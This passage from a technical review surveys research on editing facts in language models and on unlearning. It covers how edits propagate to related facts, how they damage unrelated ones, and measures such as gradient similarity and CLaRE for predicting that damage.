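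In 2023, Cohen and colleagues tested ROME, MEMIT and MEND on models with 1.5 to 20 billion parameters. Average accuracy was between 38 and 66 percent. Accuracy on subject aliasing, which tests whether an edit carries over to other names for the same person, was always at least 86 percent. Accuracy on the other criteria was much lower. On GPT-2 XL, it was 14 to 39 percent for the two kinds of composition, 27 to 39 percent for logical generalization and 34 to 39 percent for relation specificity. The edits failed to change some answers that depended on the edited fact, and they changed some answers that did not.

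In a sample of failures from LLaMA 7B edited with ROME, the model repeated the old answer about a fifth of the time and gave a non-answer such as "unknown" 45 percent of the time. In the rest, it named something wrong or produced unrelated text. On GPT-J, ROME's logical generalization was 54 percent for random subjects but under 6 percent for popular ones, perhaps because more facts depend on popular subjects.

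Cohen and colleagues got better results without changing any weights. They put the new fact in the prompt after the words "Imagine that" and scored an average of 29 points higher than ROME on LLaMA 7B.

### Chains of several facts

*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested edited models on questions that require chaining two to four facts. For example, an edit that makes Rishi Sunak the British prime minister should also change the answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" For 85 percent of the chains, GPT-J edited with ROME could recall every individual fact, but it answered only 7 percent of the chained questions correctly. Before editing, it got 41 percent right, scored against the old answers. Prompting the edited model to reason step by step raised its score to 20 percent.

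*DeepEdit* (2024) found that edits from other questions had made 998 of the 3,000 reference answers in MQuAKE's standard subset wrong. Zhong and colleagues corrected the subset in September 2024. The error affects some later results from tests that apply edits for many questions together, but not the results above, which come from applying one question's edits at a time.

Worked examples in the prompt help a great deal. In *RIPPLECOT*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2024) gave Vicuna-7B each new fact along with five examples of how to work through such a chain. The model then answered 87 percent of MQuAKE's counterfactual questions correctly, compared with 21 percent when given the new fact alone and 12 percent when edited with ROME. Vicuna-7B could evidently recall most of the other facts in the chains, but often failed to combine them with the new one without examples.

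*PropMEND* (2025) trains MEND's auxiliary network to make weight changes that also update related facts. This improved propagation on RippleEdits, but the auxiliary network is as large as the edited model. The tests covered only single edits, and longer answers tended to get worse.

### Gradient similarity

Qin and colleagues wanted to know why an edit reaches some related facts and misses others. They compared the gradients of two facts, that is, the directions in which the weights would have to move to make each answer more probable. For a fact $x$ with question $q_x$ and answer $a_x$, and a related fact $y$, they define

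$$\mathrm{GradSim}(x,y)=\cos\big(\nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_x\mid q_x),\ \nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_y\mid q_y)\big).$$

There is a simple reason to expect this number to matter. If $g_x$ and $g_y$ are the two gradients, a small step $\eta g_x$ changes the probability of $a_y$ by about

$$\eta\, g_x\cdot g_y=\eta\,\|g_x\|\,\|g_y\|\,\mathrm{GradSim}(x,y).$$

If the two gradients have equal length and a similarity of 0.6, a step that raises the first probability by 0.01 raises the second by about 0.006.

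GradSim is also related to the overlap between keys. For a single weight matrix and a single token, the gradient is the product of a column vector (the direction in which the output should move) and the key. The cosine of two gradients is therefore the cosine of their keys multiplied by the cosine of their output directions. Two questions that begin with the same name share a key at that name, so the similarity of their gradients at that token depends only on whether the same change in the output helps both answers.

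Qin and colleagues measured GradSim for ROME and MEMIT edits to GPT-2 XL and LLaMA2-7B. It correlated strongly with success on the four RippleEdits criteria that require a change (Pearson's r up to 0.85). They found no significant correlation for preservation or relation specificity. GradSim may therefore help predict whether a wanted consequence will appear, but these results don't show that it can predict unwanted ones. The researchers also point out that the correlation doesn't establish causation.

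A high GradSim doesn't guarantee that the new answer will be right. The formula uses the old answers, so it can explain why making "United States" less likely also makes "English" less likely, but not why "Arabic" should take its place. After the DiCaprio edit, models often answered "Syria" even when asked about his language. The gradient for that wrong answer was much more similar to the edit's gradient than the gradient for "Arabic" was.

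Negation fails for a similar reason. After the edit, both GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2 completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria", the new answer. A statement and its negation had very similar gradients, and the probability of the new answer rose almost equally in each.

In Baichuan, a model trained in Chinese and English, edits made in one language rarely worked in the other. The GradSim between the Chinese and English versions of the same fact was close to zero.

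### Are the right consequences defined at all?

All these tests require someone to know the correct answers after an edit. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that often nobody does. Suppose a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. They could both be American, both Canadian or both from somewhere else, and the new fact gives no reason to prefer any of these. Philosophers who study belief revision have proposed choosing the possible world most similar to the actual one, but there is no agreed way to measure that similarity.

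Many consequences of an edit are also only probable. Learning that a new species is a vertebrate should change the estimated chance that it is venomous, but experts may disagree about how much. The right change depends on what else the model believes, and Hase and colleagues knew of no editing test that accounted for this.

Researchers built an artificial world in which the right answers can be calculated. They generated text from Wikidata facts with known dependencies, such as place of birth influencing citizenship, and trained an 83-million-parameter language model on it. They then fitted a Bayesian model to the same text to calculate how each edit should change the probabilities of other facts. In one case, changing where a person studied should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician.

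The edited model gave the new answer to the edited question every time, and its accuracy on other subjects fell by at most one point, so by the usual measures the edit was almost perfectly local. But when the edit should also have changed the most likely answer to a dependent question, the model got that question right only 1 percent of the time. The model was tiny and could not handle basic logic, so a larger one might do better.

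*EVEDIT* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) formally defines an edit's consequences as everything that follows from the new fact together with a set of old facts held fixed, called the *deduction anchor*. Suppose an edit puts the Eiffel Tower in Tokyo. The tower is now in Japan if the anchor keeps Tokyo in Japan, but Tokyo is now in France if the anchor keeps the tower in France. Holding neither fact fixed leaves the tower's country undecided, and holding both fixed produces a contradiction.

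Liu and colleagues argue that most editing research holds no other facts fixed, while RippleEdits implicitly holds fixed every fact that doesn't directly contradict the edit. They prove that both choices lead to contradictions for counterfactual edits that conflict with some, but not all, of the model's prior knowledge. They propose describing an event instead of stating a bare fact. For example, an edit describing how DiCaprio moved to Damascus last year and gave up his American passport would settle most of the disputed questions in the table. In LLaMA2-7B-Chat, event descriptions made answers to related questions much more certain than bare facts did.

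RippleEdits is ambiguous about whether Prince's mother should change when an edit gives him a new sibling. In the paper's illustration, she should not. But the paper also describes a rule that the mother of a person's sibling is that person's mother too, which would give Prince a new mother.

### Writing the consequences into the model

In *ChainEdit*, Dong, Shen and colleagues (2025) work out some of an edit's consequences in advance and write them into the model along with the new fact. They searched Wikidata for chains of relations that often lead to the same result as a single relation. For example, the spouse of a person's father is usually that person's mother. They then asked a language model which of these rules generally hold. If an edit makes Carol the father of Alice, the software looks up the matching rule, asks the model for Carol's spouse, and adds a second edit that makes the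 spouse Alice's mother.

Using ChainEdit with MEMIT on Llama-3-8B-Instruct raised logical generalization on RippleEdits from 19 to 59 percent and relation specificity from 38 to 42 percent. However, the success rate of the original edit fell from nearly 100 percent to 90 percent. A version of MEMIT designed for several edits to one subject raised it back to 98 percent.

A RippleEdits question may rely on a Wikidata fact that the model doesn't know, so Dong and colleagues also tested with such questions removed. Logical generalization without ChainEdit was still only about 20 percent, so missing background knowledge was not the main cause of the low score.

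Rules still leave it ambiguous which other answers should change. If an edit makes Alice and Carol siblings, Alice's father could be changed to match Carol's, or Carol's to match Alice's. ChainEdit can store both possibilities, but a user or another program has to choose between them.

Adding more edits also puts other facts about the subject at risk. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, tested five editing methods on GPT-J. On average, 63 percent of the facts that should have changed did so correctly, but 65 percent of those that should have stayed the same became wrong. Their own method, JNO, chooses the new values for the edited fact and its consequences together, by minimizing

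$$\sum_i -\log P(o_i^*\mid v_i)+\alpha\sum_i(1+d_i)\,\|v_i-Wk_i\|^2+\beta\sum_{i<j}s_{ij}\,\|v_i-v_j\|^2.$$

The first term makes each new value $v_i$ produce the right answer $o_i^*$. The second keeps each new value close to the old one, with a larger penalty $d_i$ if the fact's key resembles the key of a fact to preserve. The third keeps the values of two facts close together when their keys are close, because a single matrix can map similar keys to very different values only if its weights are large. JNO then skips an edit if the chosen values don't make the intended answers likely enough.

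On Llama3-8B, JNO scored 72 percent on both logical generalization and relation specificity. The best scores among the other methods, which also received the related facts, were 63 and 59 percent. JNO refused about 4 percent of the edits. Without refusals, it scored about 66 percent on both measures, still ahead of the other methods. When Huang and colleagues removed the second term, relation specificity fell by 16 points but logical generalization fell by only one. Removing the third term mainly reduced the spread of edits to related facts. JNO still got more than a quarter of the relation-specificity questions wrong, and people or software still have to decide which facts belong on which list.

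### Leaving the inference to the model

Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, argue that the text of an edit can never determine how the model's other answers will change. Training on "DiCaprio is a citizen of Syria" constrains only the probabilities for that sentence. Infinitely many models would fit it equally well but give different answers about the capital of his country. The original model and details of the editing method, even minor settings such as the learning rate, determine which of these models results.

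But a model that can reason may not need the edit to cover those other questions. It can recall that DiCaprio is a Syrian citizen and that the capital of Syria is Damascus, then combine the two. Ye and colleagues tested this by asking edited chat models multi-hop questions as an ordinary user would. Another language model graded the answers for agreement with the new fact. Qwen3.5-9B scored 66 out of 100 after ROME edits and 6 without them. With MEMIT, scores ranged from 47 for the weakest of four models to 61 for Qwen3.5-9B, the strongest. In 2023, GPT-J edited with ROME had answered only 7 percent of MQuAKE's chained questions correctly. The datasets and scoring differ, but much of the early failure probably came from the models and the way researchers questioned them.

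After ROME edits, Qwen3.5-9B's answers were graded fully right on 57 percent of the questions and fully wrong on 24 percent. In 81 percent of its correct answers, the model stated the edited fact first and then reasoned from it.

This works best for consequences that follow by combining facts, like the capital of DiCaprio's new country. For his language or his home, the model has to make its own assumptions about details the edit leaves out. Reasoning also doesn't stop an edit from changing answers that should stay the same. When Ye and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-9B prompts about other properties of a subject edited with MEMIT, the model preferred the edited answer to the correct one in 75 percent of cases. They measured this on plain text completion, so the rate in conversation could differ.

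## Which unrelated facts does an edit disturb, and can the damage be predicted?

An edit can change a model's answers to questions logically unrelated to the edit. Asking the edited model every question again would reveal these changes, but only after the damage is done, and it would take too long for a large collection of facts. Researchers have therefore looked for signs that predict the damage before an edit, as they have for unlearning and steering.

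### Similar internal states

Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos*, predict interference between two facts from how similarly the unedited model represents them. They run the model on a prompt for each fact, such as "The place of birth of Audrey Hepburn is", and record the residual-stream vector $h$ at the last token of the subject's name in one intermediate layer. Their score, CLaRE, is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

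$$\mathrm{CLaRE}(i,j)=\frac{h_i\cdot h_j}{\|h_i\|\,\|h_j\|}.$$

They use the deepest layer that earlier experiments linked to recalling facts, which is layer 9 in Llama3-8B and GPT-J and layer 18 in GPT-2 XL. A layer about a third of the way through the model works almost as well.

CLaRE is cruder than the overlap $p$ in the ROME formula, which gives the exact shift in one matrix's output. CLaRE compares residual-stream vectors instead of keys, and it doesn't whiten them. But its scores don't depend on the editing method, so one set can serve for all methods.

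To test the score, Baser and colleagues collected 11,427 facts about 6,140 subjects. For each of three models, they chose 1,000 pairs of facts, with one fact to edit and one control fact that should stay the same. They made the edits with ROME, MEMIT, AlphaEdit and two other methods, PRUNE and RECT. They then measured the distance between the model's logits (the scores it converts into probabilities) for the control fact before and after the edit, and the change in the log-probability of the original answer.

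The table gives the range of rank correlations across the five editing methods. A correlation of 1 means the score ranks the control facts exactly by how much they changed, and 0 means it gives no information about that order. GradSim is the gradient similarity that Qin and colleagues used to predict wanted consequences.

| Model | Logits: CLaRE | Logits: GradSim | Log-probability: CLaRE | Log-probability: GradSim |
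|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.85–0.92 | 0.54–0.56 | 0.75–0.82 | 0.53–0.56 |
| GPT-J | 0.86–0.92 | 0.63–0.69 | 0.80–0.85 | 0.51–0.60 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 0.80–0.88 | 0.39–0.47 | 0.70–0.80 | 0.31–0.47 |

CLaRE did better in every comparison. This may be partly because GradSim can be negative, while both measures of damage ignore direction. If two facts have opposite gradients, GradSim ranks the pair lowest, even though editing one fact would change the other.

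The correlations with log-probability are more useful than those with logits, because adding the same number to every logit counts as a large shift in the logits but leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The Llama3 results are less certain than they look, because a layer-by-layer analysis of the same pairs gives correlations of only 0.62 to 0.71 with the logit shift.

The choice of pairs probably raised all of these numbers. Baser and colleagues picked pairs whose logit shifts in a trial with AlphaEdit covered a wide range, and a score usually correlates better with an outcome when the sample includes many extreme cases. Most pairs in their collection score between 0.2 and 0.6, and they saw almost no damage in that range. A random sample would consist mainly of such pairs, which are hard to rank.

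Above a score of about 0.7, the damage rose steeply and became more variable. After an edit that made London the capital of Denmark, GPT-2 XL's log-probability for Stockholm as the capital of Sweden changed by only 0.07, despite a score of 0.88. Baser and colleagues list this among several pairs with high scores and little damage. The damage was larger in some of their other examples. When an edit to Llama3 made English the official language of Germany, the log-probability of Polish as the official language of Poland changed by 1.43. If that is a natural logarithm, the probability changed by a factor of about four.

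They suggest that a cosine similarity of 0.7 may be a real boundary in the model's geometry, because it corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. That seems doubtful, since cosine similarity also depends on how much all of a model's vectors have in common. They describe their evidence as correlational and don't claim that similar representations cause the damage.

### Shared wording

Gated editors often confuse prompts that share words, and edits to weights have a similar problem. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEdit to make 2,000 successive CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B. They then asked the model about subjects that the edits should not affect, using either the wording of an edit or different wording. For example, if an edit changed the answer to "The Space Needle is located in the city of", a prompt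 with the same wording would put another building's name into that sentence, while a prompt with different wording would ask for that building's city in other words.

| Effect on the unrelated prompt | Same wording as the edit | Different wording |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable next token changed | 56.6% | 49.3% |
| Probability that moved among the likeliest tokens | 56.1% | 49.3% |
| An edited answer for the same relation appeared in the top 50 tokens | 8.5% | 4.3% |

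Shared wording made the top answer more likely to change, but only by about seven percentage points. Almost half of the top answers changed without it, so wording can't be the main cause of the damage. Its true effect may be larger than this comparison suggests, because each prompt was also exposed to the other 1,999 edits, some of which probably used sentences like those in the "different wording" group.

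### Facts with popular answers

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, looked at the facts instead of the model's representations. They built a graph of 432,562 facts checked against Wikidata, in which two facts are linked if they share an entity. They define a fact's popularity as the number of facts in the graph with the same answer, so a fact about an obscure company is popular if its answer is "United States". Popularity correlates moderately with how often the answer appears in Wikipedia (0.41) and weakly with page views (0.26).

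The study updated facts in four models with 2 to 31 billion parameters, for example by changing the capital of France from Paris to Lyon. It used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. Each update used 150 questions about the new fact and 500 other questions meant to limit the damage. The study then tested facts one to five links away in the graph that the model had gotten right before the update. Facts this close can be related to the update, though most don't follow from it.

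Across about 139,000 tests, 36 percent of the correct answers became wrong. The rate ranged from 21 percent in Gemma-4-31B to 52 percent in Qwen3.5-9B. In all four models, answers about popular facts became wrong more often than answers about rare ones, whether or not the updated fact was itself popular. Earlier research found that models have more trouble learning and retaining rare facts. The two findings are compatible, because Zhang and colleagues tested only facts the models already knew.

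The claim that updates to popular facts also spread more errors has less support. The pattern was clear in Qwen3.5-9B but noisier in the other models. It also reversed in a later experiment on Qwen3.5-9B, where updates to ten popular facts made 80.5 percent of the tested answers wrong and updates to ten rare facts made 85.1 percent wrong.

In that experiment, the error rate fell only from 94 percent at one link to 75 percent at five. Damage that fades so little with distance looks more like a general decline than errors spreading from fact to fact. Zhang and colleagues checked for a general decline with only 50 unrelated questions. They also required an exact match with the expected name or one of its aliases, so a correct answer phrased differently after the update could count as an error.

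Similar names explained very few of the errors. When the updated entity and the tested one had almost the same name, 64 percent of the answers became wrong, compared with about 35 percent when the names were dissimilar. But less than 1 percent of all pairs had such similar names. Hu and colleagues likewise found large overlaps between keys for only a few pairs.

It isn't clear why popular facts are more vulnerable. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these facts share internal pathways with more of the model's knowledge. After updates to popular facts, attention to the entity in a question did change more for facts one link away, but the results at greater distances were mixed. Another possibility is that changing the probability of a common answer affects every question with that answer.

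### Probability moves among the other tokens

*Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Hakimi, Lei and colleagues, 2026) measured how suppressing a token in one passage affects a model's predictions of that token elsewhere. To stop the model from reproducing a memorized passage, the method finds MLP neurons that promote the passage's next token and changes the vectors they add to the residual stream. With at most five such changes per passage in OLMo-7B, an edit spoiled 19 percent of the model's correct predictions of the same tokens in other contexts. Accuracy on three general tests moved by less than 0.4 points, so the damage was almost undetectable on those tests.

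Fine-tuning can suppress tokens in a less visible way. Jeong and colleagues derive this from the gradient of the cross-entropy loss. For a token $v$ with logit $z_v$ and probability $p_v$, the gradient with respect to $z_v$ is $p_v - 1$ if $v$ is the new answer and $p_v$ otherwise. Training therefore lowers every other token's logit in proportion to its probability, so the logits of the most likely alternatives fall the most.

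Suppose the old answer has a probability of 0.6, a second candidate has 0.3 and the new answer has 0.1. A step of size 1 on the logits lowers the old answer's logit by 0.6 and the second candidate's by 0.3. The old answer goes from twice as likely as the second candidate to about 1.5 times as likely. A test of whether the new answer comes first would not detect this change. In a real model, the step changes weights that all prompts share, so it can also lower the old answer's logit on prompts where that answer is still correct.

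Their training objective, KLOD, limits this movement:

$$L = L_{\text{odds}} + 0.6\,L_{\text{nt}} + 1.2\,L_{\text{prefix}}.$$

The first term raises the new answer's probability, but only up to a chosen threshold. $L_{\text{nt}}$ is the KL divergence between the distributions before and after editing, with the new answer removed from each and the remaining probabilities rescaled to sum to one. $L_{\text{prefix}}$ is the ordinary KL divergence at earlier positions in the prompt, where nothing should change.

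After 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama3-8B-Instruct, the KL divergence at the answers to unrelated prompts averaged 1.1 with KLOD and 10.1 with LocFT-BF, which uses plain cross-entropy. Removing $L_{\text{nt}}$ from KLOD lowered locality from 45 to 9 percent, while removing $L_{\text{prefix}}$ lowered it only to 41 percent. Therefore, uncontrolled changes in the other tokens' probabilities seem to cause much of the damage on this dataset. On ZsRE, the two terms mattered about equally.

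Jeong and colleagues also checked which tokens replaced the original predictions. Without either KL term, 98 percent of the predictions on unrelated CounterFact prompts changed. Of all predictions, 19 percent changed to a token from the new answer of the edit paired with that prompt, and 79 percent changed to some other token. Jeong and colleagues did not separately count new answers from the remaining 2,999 edits, which may account for some of those other tokens.

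### What happens as edits accumulate?

According to Jeong and colleagues, several groups found in 2024 that repeated editing could damage a model: models edited with ROME could collapse, longer series of edits made models forget earlier edits, and reasoning and question answering got worse. Newer methods can make many more edits, but some still fail abruptly. The table shows tests by Jeong and colleagues on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with CounterFact. Each cell gives the edit success rate, then locality, in percent.

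| Method | 500 edits | 1,000 edits | 3,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, one edit at a time | 100 / 1.5 | 100 / 1.3 | 0.7 / 0.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 82.1 / 20.2 | 88.1 / 20.1 | 0 / 0.1 |
| KLOD | 99.8 / 44.9 | 99.7 / 34.1 | 99.6 / 29.5 |

AlphaEdit's success rate was still rising at 1,000 edits, so it did not predict the collapse. The timing of the collapse also depends on the model. In Llama3-8B-Instruct, AlphaEdit's success rate was still 80 percent after 3,000 edits, although other tests showed a sharp decline by 5,000.

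KLOD's locality declined more gradually. On ZsRE with Llama3-8B-Instruct, it fell from over 85 percent after 3,000 edits to around 60 percent after 150,000, compared with about 30 percent for LocFT-BF. Both methods train on all the edits together in shuffled batches, so the results show how the damage grows with the number of facts but do not test edits that arrive one after another. The researchers' interpretation is that small movements among the other tokens build up edit by edit.

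Hakimi and colleagues tested successive edits by suppressing the same 100 passages in OLMo-7B in three different orders, without restoring the original weights between edits. The table shows the average rise in perplexity on Wikipedia text, from a starting value of 16.59. REVS is an earlier method that makes about 376 changes per passage.

| Passages suppressed | Up to 5 changes each | Up to 20 changes each | REVS |
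|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.01 |
| 25 | 0.93 | 2.26 | 0.59 |
| 50 | 1.30 | 3.21 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 52.88 | 255.17 | 2.10 |

The number of changes predicts the damage poorly. REVS made about 75 times as many changes as the five-change version but did far less harm. It also suppressed fewer of the passages. After all 100 edits, the model could still reproduce 26 percent of them, compared with 4 percent for the five-change version.

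The averages at 100 passages combine very different results from three editing orders. With up to five changes per passage, perplexity rose by about 1.5 in one order, 49 in another and 108 in the third. With up to 20 changes, the increases were about 8, 10 and 747. The method chooses and calculates each edit on a model that earlier edits have already changed, so the edits themselves depend on the order. If each edit instead added a fixed shift, the total would be the same in any order. Scores computed from the original model can't account for this dependence on order.

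*KnowledgeSmith* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applied AlphaEdit and an unlearning method to models with 1 to 123 billion parameters, using up to 10,000 training samples. It reports that using more data can make updated facts contradict the model's other knowledge. Edits to broad concepts were also more likely than edits to specific ones to change related facts by mistake.

### Choosing what to protect and what to test

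A forecast can help a developer choose which facts to protect during an edit. Zhang and colleagues tried this by fine-tuning with a penalty that keeps the model's outputs on 100 chosen questions close to the original outputs. They compared several ways of choosing the questions, making 100 updates at once each time. The tested facts shared no entities with the updates or the protected questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers that became wrong.

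| Updates and model | No protection | Popular | Random | Rare | Similar to the updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact, Qwen3.5-9B | 89.9 | 72.1 | 76.4 | 86.3 | 79.6 |
| CounterFact, Gemma-4-31B | 76.5 | 55.7 | 68.5 | 65.9 | 77.7 |
| MQuAKE, Qwen3.5-9B | 89.7 | 41.4 | 48.3 | 69.8 | 50.7 |
| MQuAKE, Gemma-4-31B | 9.3 | 6.2 | 35.1 | 17.5 | 8.2 |

Protecting popular facts worked best in all four cases, but in three of them at least 41 percent of the answers still became wrong. In Qwen3.5-9B, protecting random questions gave most of the same benefit. In Gemma on MQuAKE, protecting random questions made the damage almost four times as large. This is hard to explain and suggests that results from a single batch of updates may be unreliable.

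Choosing questions similar to the updates worked less well than choosing popular ones. But Zhang and colleagues judged similarity with a separate model that compares sentences, so this result is weak evidence about CLaRE, which uses the edited model's representations. Baser and colleagues propose using CLaRE to choose which facts to protect, but have not built it into an editing method.

CLaRE is more immediately useful for choosing what to test. For Llama3-8B, it stores about 16 kilobytes per fact, while GradSim stores a gradient of about 32 gigabytes. CLaRE's smaller storage makes it practical to compare all 65 million pairs of facts in the collection. In one group of 1,149 closely connected facts in GPT-J, 88 percent of the links joined facts about different subjects, so a test limited to the edited subject would have missed most of them.

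The resulting lists can still be long. In GPT-J, Kate Winslet's citizenship has a score above 0.7 with 1,257 other facts, or 11 percent of the collection. Baser and colleagues describe these as facts that the edit "affects", but the count is based on similar representations, not measured changes. A developer with time for only 100 questions could start with the highest-scoring facts and add some chosen at random. The random sample would give an estimate of the average damage and might reveal changes the scores failed to predict. In a long series of edits, it would also make sense to recompute the scores periodically, because each edit changes the model.

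## Can a body of knowledge be removed without harming what lies near it?

Bodies of knowledge overlap. A model that should forget biology may still need to answer questions about medicine, and much of medicine is biology. Removing one subject therefore unavoidably causes some loss in related subjects, even if the model never saw the unwanted text. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained one model on English Wikipedia and another on Wikipedia without its biology articles. The second model was worse at predicting articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. An unlearning method can at best avoid adding to that loss.

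### Three unlearning objectives

*Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) compared three methods that work quite differently. In the formulas below, $\mathrm{CE}$ is the average cross-entropy per token, $\theta$ is the current weights and $\theta_0$ is the original weights.

**Weighted gradient ascent (WGA)** lowers the loss on retained text and raises it on the text to forget:

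$$L_{\text{WGA}} = \mathrm{CE}(\theta;\text{retain}) - \lambda\,\mathrm{CE}_w(\theta;\text{forget}).$$

Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so plain gradient ascent keeps lowering a token's probability long after the model has stopped predicting it. WGA multiplies each token's loss by $p^\alpha$, where $p$ is the token's current probability, so tokens the model predicts confidently get the most weight. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the value in this experiment, a token with a probability of 0.9 gets a weight of 0.99, and one with a probability of 0.001 gets a weight of 0.50.

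**Weight divergence regularization (WDR)** doesn't use the forget set in its objective at all:

$$L_{\text{WDR}} = \mathrm{CE}(\theta;\text{retain}) - \lambda\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{n}\textstyle\sum_i(\theta_i-\theta_{0,i})^2}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of weights. Training moves the weights as far as it can from their original values while keeping the loss on retained text low. This also removes knowledge that the model doesn't use on the retained text.

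**Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU)**, which comes from Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, works on the activations $h$ at one layer:

$$L_{\text{RMU}} = \|h_\theta(x_{\text{forget}}) - c\,u\|^2 + \beta\,\|h_\theta(x_{\text{retain}}) - h_{\theta_0}(x_{\text{retain}})\|^2.$$

The first term pushes activations on the forget set toward a random direction $u$, scaled by $c$, which leaves little usable information for later layers. The second term keeps activations on retained text near their original values. Training updates only the MLP weights of that layer and the two before it. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) objects that the first term does not select which features it disturbs, which is a problem when forgotten and retained knowledge overlap.

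### Six models with different degrees of separation

Interpretability researchers have long suspected that unlearning does more harm when the model uses the same representations, parameters or processing for knowledge it should forget and knowledge it should keep. Earlier tests varied the data or the unlearning algorithm. Wybitul and colleagues kept both fixed and varied the model.

They trained six models, each with 254 million parameters, on the same 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. To separate biology from everything else, they used selective gradient masking (SGTM), a training method that Shilov and colleagues had developed. SGTM reserves a small part of every layer for one topic, in this case one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP units. It then treats different texts differently:

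| Training text | What SGTM does |
|---|---|
| Biology articles (3.7% of tokens) | Updates only the reserved weights |
| A random 10% of other text | Sets the reserved weights to zero, so the rest of the model learns to work without them |
| The remaining 90% of other text | Updates all weights as usual |

The models used SGTM for none of their training, or for the last 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 percent of it. On three measures of distance, the final layer's activations for biology text were farther from those for other text in models that used more SGTM. Most of the increase came between 40 and 60 percent.

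The researchers then ran each unlearning method on each model with four to six settings and five random seeds. The methods received no information about the reserved weights. The table compares the models when the loss on biology text had risen by 0.4, which makes perplexity about 1.5 times its original value.

| Method | Rise in retained loss, most separated models vs. ordinary model | Complication |
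|---|---|---|
| WGA | About 4 times smaller | None of note |
| WDR | About 1.3 times smaller | Standard errors overlap |
| RMU | About 4 times smaller | The 20% model did about as well as the most separated ones |

This is the most direct evidence so far that entanglement causes some of the damage. It isn't conclusive, because SGTM may also change other properties of a model, as Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge. The models also fell into two clusters, one at 40 percent or below and the other at 60 percent or above, so the experiment shows little about how the damage varies between them.

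The choice of method mattered more than the degree of separation. RMU raised the loss on retained text about a hundredth as much as WDR did. But the knowledge RMU suppresses is easy to recover. In a test by Shilov and colleagues, fine-tuning on 13 million tokens of biology text returned a model treated with RMU to its original performance on biology. A model trained without articles on biology or related subjects needed 92 million. RMU may do less harm to other knowledge partly because it removes so little of what it targets.

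### What happened to medicine and chemistry

Wybitul and colleagues also tracked articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. No method used these articles during unlearning, so performance on them was unprotected and fell more than on the rest of the retained text. Under WGA, the ordinary model lost about four times as much on these topics as the most separated models. The order was the same under WDR, again with overlapping errors. RMU produced no clear order, perhaps because the losses were too small to tell apart.

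Separation probably helps less with topics close to biology because SGTM can't separate them from it as well. On a logarithmic scale, it separated biology from these topics only about two-thirds as much as from everything else. Wybitul and colleagues suspect that the articles contain biology that nobody had labeled as such.

### How far does the damage reach?

In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) measured damage at greater distances and in larger models. They sorted Wikipedia passages into ten topics, drew 100 forget sets of 50 passages each, and unlearned each set separately from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They used plain gradient ascent and two gentler methods, NPO and UNDIAL. NPO treats the unwanted text as a rejected answer in preference training, and UNDIAL trains the model on its own predictions after adjusting the logits.

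In all six combinations of model and method, average damage was greatest on the forget set, smaller on other passages about the same topic, and smallest on passages about other topics. For Llama with gradient ascent, Su and colleagues also asked multiple-choice questions about the passages.

| Passages | Perplexity after ÷ before | Accuracy before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Forget set | 4.97 | 61.4% → 52.1% |
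| Same topic | 3.49 | 57.9% → 54.3% |
| Other topics | 2.31 | 59.0% → 56.2% |

Accuracy fell almost as much on other topics as on the forget set's own topic. Gradient ascent has no term that protects retained text, so much of the damage to other topics could be a general decline in the model. NPO and UNDIAL did far less harm, but they also forgot less, raising perplexity on the forget set to only 1.05 to 1.65 times its original value.

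Su and colleagues then tried to predict the damage before unlearning. Their target was the damage to an evaluation set $e$ relative to the forgetting achieved on the forget set $f$:

$$\rho = \frac{\log(\mathrm{PPL}_e^{\text{after}}/\mathrm{PPL}_e^{\text{before}})}{\log(\mathrm{PPL}_f^{\text{after}}/\mathrm{PPL}_f^{\text{before}})}.$$

A value of 0 means no damage on the evaluation set, and 1 means as much damage as on the forget set. The perplexities in the table correspond to about 0.78 for the same topic and 0.52 for other topics.

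They computed 80 features of each pair of sets, such as text lengths and the distance between the sets' average sentence embeddings, and fitted three kinds of regression model. When they left out one topic at a time, the best regression explained 82 to 87 percent of the variation in $\rho$ in five of the six combinations, and 53 percent for NPO on Qwen. On a separate topic that they had held out entirely, it explained 58 to 89 percent.

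Those numbers are somewhat inflated because they come from whichever regression did best in each case. For Qwen with gradient ascent on the last topic, the best regression explained 75 percent of the variation, but the other two explained 50 and 26 percent. The paper also reports inconsistent rank correlations for UNDIAL, giving 0.86 to 0.90 across both models in one place and 0.59 for Llama in another, apparently under the same protocol.

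The most useful single feature was the distance between the two sets' average embeddings. Unlearning did less damage when the sets were farther apart. These embeddings come from a separate sentence encoder, so the forecast needs less access to the model than CLaRE, which reads the model's activations. But fitting the regression first requires many unlearning runs. Su and colleagues recommend using the forecast to rank candidate forget sets, followed by a full evaluation.

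### Which forgotten facts survive?

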